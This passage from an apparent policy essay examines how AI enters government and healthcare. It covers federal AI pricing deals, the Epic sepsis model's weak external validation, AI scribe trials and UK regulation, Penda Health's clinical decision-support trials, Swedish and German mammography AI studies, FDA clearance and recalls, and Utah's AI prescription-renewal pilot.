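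Microsoft replied that its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security, and that agencies were free to go elsewhere. The upgrades strengthened the government's defences. But former employees said the company expected customers to find leaving too difficult, and managers had asked for forecasts of how many would end up paying. Anthropic's position at the Pentagon grew in a similar way. According to Ma, Michael told the All-In podcast that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while rivals had been slower to send engineers to work with customers.

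Suppose a vendor gives the benefits office a tool free for a year, while a rival charges $150,000 a year. When the free year ends, switching to the rival would cost $300,000 in rebuilding and retraining. Three years with the rival would then cost $750,000, so the first vendor can charge up to $250,000 a year before leaving would save the office money. The office saves $150,000 in the free year but may pay up to $300,000 more than the rival's price over the next three. It could avoid this by agreeing on the later price before it installs the tool, when it can still choose the rival without paying to switch.

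Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, similarly argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that the deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but staff come to depend on the tools they know, and agencies lose bargaining power before renewal. Removing a tool may also lead staff to keep using it secretly. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

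GSA defends the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. Cheap access to several models at once also gives agencies the choice that the Pentagon lacked. These are good reasons for a pilot, but by GSA's count the deals reached about 3.5 million federal employees, far too many for a limited trial. To run one, an agency would have had to set its own limits and decide in advance what would make it stop.

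The first renewals have been milder than Tillipman's warning might suggest. GSA's *Buy SI* price list, updated on 25 November 2026, shows large discounts for two more years.

| Model | First price | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | $1 | 40 per cent off usage until January 2029 |
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off usage until December 2028 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until February 2027 |
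| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |

The new agreements for Claude and ChatGPT require no minimum spending, so an agency can leave without paying a penalty. But their price now depends on use, so a 20-fold increase in use, which cost nothing extra at the flat $1 price, would multiply the bill by about 20. GSA warns that these costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits. When the current Gemini offer ends, its reseller requires customers to renew at a price per user.

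## Clinical tools adopted before independent testing

Hospitals often get AI from suppliers they already use, much as federal agencies do. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had properly checked its accuracy. Doctors later began using AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, before anyone had published a randomised trial of them. In Nairobi, a chain of clinics used a language model to check clinicians' decisions and reworked it within weeks of a wider rollout.

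### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. It is hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4 per cent rise in mortality for every hour treatment is delayed. Epic's model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a chosen level.

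*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's scores with actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

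Roughly 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged about 181 of the 1,000, including 22 with sepsis, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33 per cent, and its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12 per cent. Doctors had already given most of those 22 patients timely antibiotics and had been slow to treat only about 5, so staff would have had to look into 181 alerts to help 5 people.

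Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, it could score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which does not help those doctors. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

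The Michigan team found this using only scores and medical records, which any hospital could have collected in a silent trial, with nobody acting on the model's alerts. Michigan Medicine had 1,000 stays in less than two weeks. A sample of that size would have contained about 66 cases of sepsis, enough to show with reasonable confidence that the model missed more than half.

### The exemption for decision support

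US law did not make hospitals or Epic run such a test. The FDA reviews many diagnostic products before sale, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals about their patients. The exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record.
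- It supports or advises a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

A company could decide for itself that its product met these conditions and start selling it without asking the FDA. Epic's model used ordinary records and left treatment to doctors and nurses, but it fit the last condition poorly because staff could not easily check how a proprietary formula had weighed dozens of facts, especially in an emergency. They could only see the score and look at the patient.

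In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that treated software that raises sepsis alerts as a medical device. By then hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for four years. FDA guidance does not bind companies, and hospitals went on using the model.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Without it, the FDA might have to review every reminder that a patient is due a blood test, and hospitals would wait longer for simple tools that prevent mistakes. But the exemption depends on a professional being able to catch bad advice, which is difficult when a tool's main fault is failing to send alerts, because the doctor then has no recommendation to review.

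### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trained the new model on a clinical definition of sepsis and had each hospital tune it on its own past patients. The tuning addressed another weakness of the original, whose accuracy varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

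Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The table shows the results at two of the sites per 1,000 patients, alongside those from the earlier study.

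| Per 1,000 visits or stays | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Caught by an alert | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 159 | about 165 | about 40 |

At Michigan, the new version catches a much larger share of sepsis cases for about the same number of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two studies define sepsis differently and because researchers in the newer study set the alert level so that the model would catch 60 per cent of cases. They also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, since Epic advises against relying on scores that early. This removed 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

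Unless the hospital silences repeat alerts, staff must still deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within the next 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the model saves lives.

Hospitals had come to rely on these alerts so heavily for patient care that the researchers could not do the ideal test, which would have run both versions silently on the same patients. They ran only the old version silently. The researchers used doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures to identify sepsis, so if the new alerts changed how often doctors ordered these, the new version may look better than it is.

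Published evidence had led to a better version, but each hospital had to decide whether to install it, and many did not. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the original in two county emergency departments using data from 2023. The model caught 15 per cent of sepsis cases, and the typical alert gave no advance warning.

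### AI scribes before the trials

An AI scribe records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. The appeal is that doctors type less during appointments. *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout* (2025), from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a pilot that the group began with 18 doctors in July 2023. A year later there were more than 800 users. By April 2025 the group had offered scribes to all its doctors, and more than 3,000 clinicians used them routinely. Journals published the first randomised trials of AI scribes that November and December.

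England followed a similar course. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* describes a pilot that ran at nine London sites from May 2024 to April 2025. NHS England, which oversees the country's public health service, issued its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. Its *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes scribes to hospital boards as an important opportunity to improve care and productivity.

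Many clinicians began using AI scribes before the London pilot had published its results. In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to warn that several products were in widespread use without meeting NHS standards, and told organisations to stop using them, according to Tech Monitor. The letter in effect imposed a gate after the tools were already in use. According to SSLMCs, which advises family doctors, an organisation had to assess clinical safety and data protection before using a scribe, and any product that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category.

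Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) quotes the letter's warning that liability would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians". The warning gave clinicians a strong reason to comply, but it also left family doctors liable for products whose accuracy they had few means of checking.

The device requirement did not last. On 29 July 2026 Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance under which a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing and record codes for a clinician to review. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), classification depends on the maker's stated purpose, so the same software is a device if its maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis. A disclaimer does not exempt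 a product whose sales material makes medical claims.

The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that an AI scribe selects what is important enough to include, and so can influence a diagnosis without suggesting one. A summary that omits a patient's chest pain might mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong recommendation. Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital lead, warned that light regulation now "risks a much larger correction further down the line".

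The loss to patients may be smaller than this suggests. British rules require an outside body to certify only devices in Class IIa or above, so a Class I registration never meant that anyone independent had tested the scribe. Trusts also keep their own duties under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which limits pilots to four months, forbids organisations to use a pilot to avoid compliance, and asks them to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But many trusts will each have to repeat work that a single national test could have done. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent on the day of the MHRA's announcement, promises national help with adoption, starting in outpatient clinics.

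### What the scribe trials measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. Researchers randomly assigned them to Microsoft's DAX scribe, its rival Nabla, or their usual note-writing. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 72,000 consultations. Nabla users spent nearly 10 per cent less time on notes than the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, while DAX produced no significant saving. Both scribes may have eased burnout. Doctors said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors, and the researchers recorded one mild safety incident.

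A 10 per cent saving is useful but modest. It would save a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes about 12 minutes. The London pilot had reported a 51.7 per cent reduction in documentation time. The two figures may measure different tasks, but a hospital that budgeted for the larger one could save much less time than it expected.

The second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, focused on clinicians' well-being. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes how 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves of 22, in random order, with those still waiting serving as a comparison. Burnout scores fell. Consultant360's summary of the paper adds that the accuracy and quality of notes did not suffer, but clinicians' professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

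Early adopters were right that scribes would relieve some strain, but any who expected every product to save a lot of time were wrong. The trials provide much less evidence about errors. The two scribe groups at UCLA had a combined total of roughly 48,000 consultations. If a scribe led to serious harm once in 50,000 consultations, the trial would probably have included one case or none, but a health service with 50 million consultations a year would have about a thousand cases annually.

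### Tracking errors at Veterans Affairs

People will notice harm that rare only if someone collects reports of it. In 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) looked for a system that collected such reports for generative AI and did not find one.

The investigation concerned two general chat tools available to VA staff, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, not dedicated scribes. Clinicians were using them to help with patients' records. In a January memo, VA OIG (2026) warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify or track the risks. Officials had introduced the tools through an informal collaboration between two AI leaders, without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. The memo quotes a warning from the department's technology staff that generative AI brings "new risks and unknown consequences".

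VA OIG's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), the review found that the department had not labelled the chat tools high-impact, although it had given that label to its AI scribe. The scribe therefore needed human oversight and testing before deployment, while a doctor could paste notes into a chat window and get a similar summary from a tool that had met neither requirement.

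Staff also had no dedicated way to report a safety event involving an AI-written record, according to VA OIG. If a chatbot dropped a drug allergy from a summary and a patient had a reaction, the hospital might record a medication error without connecting it to the chatbot. The inspector general had not shown that this had happened to anyone, but found that the department would have struggled to know if it had. The official in charge of the health service accepted two of the three recommendations and the third, on oversight of chat tools, in principle.

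### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 it gave them AI Consult, a tool that sent visit notes to a language model when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 of these cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

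Penda rebuilt the tool and introduced the second version in January 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked the record automatically as the clinician worked through it. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. A red pop-up warned of a possible safety problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge the warning but could overrule it.

Staff found several faults before release. Acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Early versions also raised red alerts when a patient's history lacked details that no busy clinic in Nairobi would have recorded.

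*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the release that followed. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, though its two comparison groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

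During the first month, a settling-in period, Penda found that the tool was barely changing what clinicians did. Between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts. Staff who sat in on consultations found that one reason was speed. The system slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, so advice sometimes arrived after the decision. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

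Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also rewrote the tool's instructions so that it no longer called for tests the clinics did not offer. From March, Penda added coaching, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

| Reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the tool | First month | From 1 March |
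|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6%, possibly chance | 16% |
| Treatment | 4%, possibly chance | 13% |

By the end, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in about 20 per cent of visits, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57 to 49 per 100 visits, and diagnostic errors from about 34 to 29. Clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, which suggests that, at least in the short term, they were learning from the tool rather than losing skill by relying on it.

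It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the redesign, because Penda changed the software and the coaching at about the same time, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. The doctors who rated the visits also often disagreed about whether an error had occurred. The median consultation took longer with the tool, 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which adds up to more than an hour and a half for a clinician with 30 patients.

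Reviewers judged that two deaths during the study of the tool in live use might have been preventable. In the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died. The tool had generated red alerts recommending oxygen, but its display was not yet reliable, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, the tool ran silently, which kept both its good advice and its mistakes from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain in that group died after the tool had generated alerts that nobody treating the patient could see.

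### The later randomised trial

OpenAI made the model used in the first study, paid for the research, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and another ten at Penda. Random assignment and raters who knew nothing of the tool limit the scope for bias, but a result this favourable needed a test by people with less at stake.

A trial soon followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran it at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though three of the authors came from Penda. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned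 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Its main outcome was whether patients got better.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. Some clinicians and clinics saw far more patients in one group than the other. After adjusting for this, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. A trial would need roughly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent.

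The tool did improve the records. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used it. Of 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts, they rated 92 per cent safe and appropriate and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of those cases. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ detectably between the groups. The extra consultation time had almost disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

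Better notes may not mean better health, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician writes. The trial could also have missed real benefits. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the new comparison group may have kept habits learned from the tool. Two weeks is also too short for some conditions. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public that AI Consult had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. If she had missed it, the child might have shown no visible harm within 14 days.

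### Who could measure and who could change the tool

Penda learned more in ten weeks than most hospitals using Epic's original model learned in three years. It had a comparison group from the first day, so it could see that the tool made little difference even though the advice was good. Without that group, Penda could have concluded very little from an unresolved-alert rate of 35 to 40 per cent. Penda also wrote the model's instructions and worked with its records-system supplier, so the people who found a problem could have it fixed within weeks.

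Michigan's researchers could measure Epic's model just as well, but they could not change it. They had to publish their results and wait for Epic to release a new version, which every other hospital then had to act on separately. Likewise, a hospital that buys an AI scribe can switch it off, but only the vendor can correct a model that mistranscribes a regional accent. NHS England now advises trusts to secure contract rights to audit products and deal with poor performance, including when the vendor updates the model.

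Penda also could have learned some of its lessons only through real use on a fairly large scale. The delays grew with the number of clinicians on the system, so a pilot with five users might have missed them. That supports Gans's argument that some faults appear only with adoption. The sepsis model's low accuracy, however, could be detected in existing records, so hospitals gained nothing by discovering it after they had started responding to the alerts.

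## Medical AI admitted by trial, clearance or supervised pilot

Epic could sell its sepsis alert without FDA clearance, but other medical AI has had to pass a gate. Swedish researchers tested AI that helps read mammograms in a randomised trial. The FDA clears most AI devices by comparing them with products already on sale. In Utah, a chatbot renews prescriptions while doctors check its decisions, with less checking planned if it does well.

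### Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer and radiologists are scarce, so AI could save them a lot of time. It could also cause a programme to miss tumours that a second reader would have caught, and nobody would know until the women fell ill.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

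*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. The analysis, published in 2023, also found that AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, as ecancer reports. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false positives, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

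Finding more cancers does not necessarily help more women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them does harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If AI is catching dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

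Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published this result in January 2026.

| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
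| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers, and narrowly did so. Their best estimate was a 12 per cent fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The announcement carried by ecancer overstates this result by presenting the 12 per cent reduction as an established effect.

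The table also shows where the higher sensitivity came from. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra tumours would therefore probably have surfaced at a later screening or not at all. The gain is much smaller if most would never have surfaced than if many women got an earlier diagnosis, and only further rounds of screening can show which is the case. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, although differences this small could also be chance.

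### Germany's study of routine use

Twelve German breast-screening sites used Vara MG, a commercial AI product that already had the European safety marking it needed for sale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at those sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them. Some authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

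In this study, known as PRAIM, the software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist who was about to pass an image it had classified as highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The researchers estimated that radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of about 18 per cent, and that those using AI did not recall more women for further tests.

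These estimates depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and their worklist already showed which examinations were tagged "normal". Some read all the normal examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the women most likely to have cancer tended to end up in the group without AI. They switched because the old software could typically enlarge all four views at once, which helps with difficult images, while Vara's viewer gained this feature only during the study. Colleagues could also compare notes more easily when they used the same program.

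The researchers had not expected this and learned about it from feedback sessions while they were still collecting data. They had to replace their original analysis plan with one that adjusted for which radiologists had read an examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
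| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be correct, as Eisemann and colleagues checked it in several ways, including a dummy comparison that should have shown no effect and came out close to zero. But relying on the result still means trusting that the model captured every important reason why a radiologist opened one viewer and not the other. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women to AI at random, so it could attribute the difference in detection to the AI-supported process itself. The Swedish result points the same way as the German one, which makes the German one more believable.

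PRAIM showed how radiologists behave when they are free to ignore the tool, which MASAI's design had ruled out. The AI classed 3,140 examinations in the comparison group as highly suspicious, but no radiologist saw a warning about them. A hospital might buy the product for its safety net and find that its staff mostly use it to read easy cases faster.

### What waiting for the trial may have cost

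Randomisation was not what made the answers slow. MASAI and PRAIM began within three months of each other, and the randomised trial reported first.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| First women screened | April 2021 | July 2021 |
| First results on detection | 2023 | January 2025 |
| Results on interval cancers | January 2026 | Needs two to three years of follow-up |

The wait was long because interval cancers take years to appear in any kind of study. A health service that adopts AI on the first day has to wait just as long to learn about them, but it exposes everyone to the AI in the meantime.

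MASAI's figures imply that a country screening a million women a year would, for each year without AI, find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening and need about 880,000 more readings by radiologists. The central estimate is that it would also have about 200 more interval cancers, but the uncertainty runs from roughly 600 more to 300 fewer. An official who delayed in 2023 therefore could not have known whether the delay was harming women or protecting them. No one has shown how many deaths an earlier rollout would have prevented, if any.

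After the 2023 results, a country could reasonably have started using AI in some regions while it waited for the remaining results. It could have withdrawn the AI easily as long as those regions kept enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. If they had used the 44 per cent saving to leave posts unfilled, going back would have taken as long as training new radiologists.

In February 2025 the British government announced another trial, EDITH, an £11 million study of AI at 30 screening sites that was to involve nearly 700,000 women. One reason to repeat Sweden's MASAI trial is that British women are invited for screening every three years and Swedish women every 18 months to two years, so a tumour that AI misses in Britain has longer to grow before the next screening. But if officials insist on counting interval cancers over the full three years, they cannot have an answer before 2028.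 Researchers also learn less from a second trial than from the first, because the largest uncertainty, whether AI would make screening worse, has already shrunk. EDITH's delay is therefore harder to justify than MASAI's was, unless sites that are doing well can expand before the last results arrive.

### How the FDA clears AI devices

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which was out of date by the time the trial finished. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, at 44.5 per cent against 45.0. The update looks like an improvement, but nobody could run a five-year trial of every version, so regulators rely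 mostly on evidence that is easier to gather.

In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k), a route named after a section of medical device law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that companies may already sell, called the predicate, but does not have to prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or any differences must raise no new kind of safety question and leave the new device as safe and effective as the predicate.

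A company whose software reads scans can often show this by running it on stored images with known diagnoses. For example, a company that wants to sell a program that marks possible lung tumours might test it on 1,000 old scans and compare the results with those of an older program with the same purpose. No patient's treatment depends on the software during the test. The FDA can ask for a clinical trial but usually does not, reasoning that a trial of something very similar to an accepted product would add little.

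That reasoning saves time and money when the older device has a good record. It is weaker when the older device was never tried on patients either, because a long line of products can then rest on comparisons with one another. Tests on stored scans also cannot show how doctors will respond to the software, so they would not have revealed that PRAIM's radiologists avoided the AI for the difficult cases.

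Requiring a new application for each important update might also lead companies to leave known faults in place, much as the EU's exemption for old systems could discourage a redesign. In PRAIM, Vara's product went through ten updates in 20 months, three of which changed the AI models. Since a law passed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, the result each must reach, and the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

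The maker of the lung program might plan to retrain it every year on new scans. The plan could allow a new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of images, with no drop for any make of scanner. Using the program to look for heart disease would be outside the plan and need a new application. Such a plan is a sensible compromise for faults that show up in stored images, but it does not test whether doctors come to trust the improved version too much.

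### Recalls of cleared devices

The best overall evidence on how well this gate works comes from recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., *JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. For most of the recalled devices, the company had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data.

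Recalls so soon after authorisation suggest that some companies were finding faults in use that they could have found beforehand. The link between recalls and missing validation supports this, but it does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. They may sell more units, so that more people notice a fault, or they may be under more pressure to launch early. A company recalls a device only when someone has detected a problem, so the 890 devices without a recall include good ones and ones that nobody was watching closely.

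The FDA uses the word "recall" for corrections as well as removals, so a software recall often means an update that hospitals install while they keep using the product. Fixing a fault this way causes the hospital little disruption, but a patient who was misdiagnosed before the update may stay misdiagnosed unless someone reviews the old scans.

In January 2026 the FDA narrowed the range of software that needs its review by revising its 2022 guidance on decision support. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation usually counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate, the program meets the other conditions for exemption, and the doctor can check the basis for the advice. Companies can therefore bring simple, useful tools to doctors sooner, but more tools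 will depend on a doctor noticing bad advice, which was the weak point of the original exemption.

The FDA was also starting the TEMPO pilot for digital devices that help people manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure or depression. Selected manufacturers may supply certain devices before authorisation while they collect and report data from real patients, so the supervised pilot partly replaces clearance for these products. Utah has gone further by letting software make a decision the law had reserved for licensed professionals.

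### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. State law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company that wants to try something new. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

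A patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in a national database. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled drugs, and it may renew only the drugs on an agreed list of about 190.

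Doctors check fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the AI has made it |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The 250-patient total covers the whole list of drugs, so doctors may see few or no renewals for a drug with unusual risks. A separate quota for each class of drug, such as blood thinners or antidepressants, would take longer to fill but would test the system on the drugs for which mistakes matter most.

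The conditions for moving past the first phase are vague. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in that phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the system must reach. State officials have written that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" first, but Doctronic and its critics could disagree about whether the same results demonstrate it.

The pilot is much easier to stop than most of the deployments in government. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. No single renewal lasts more than 90 days, and patients can go back to their usual doctor. People can still sue Doctronic, though the state agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Stopping may become harder over time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports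 that Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told the Associated Press that such tools could let doctors manage thousands more patients. A clinic that had taken on those extra patients could not easily take the work back from the AI.

### Doctors' objections

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing their prescriptions without these checks could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

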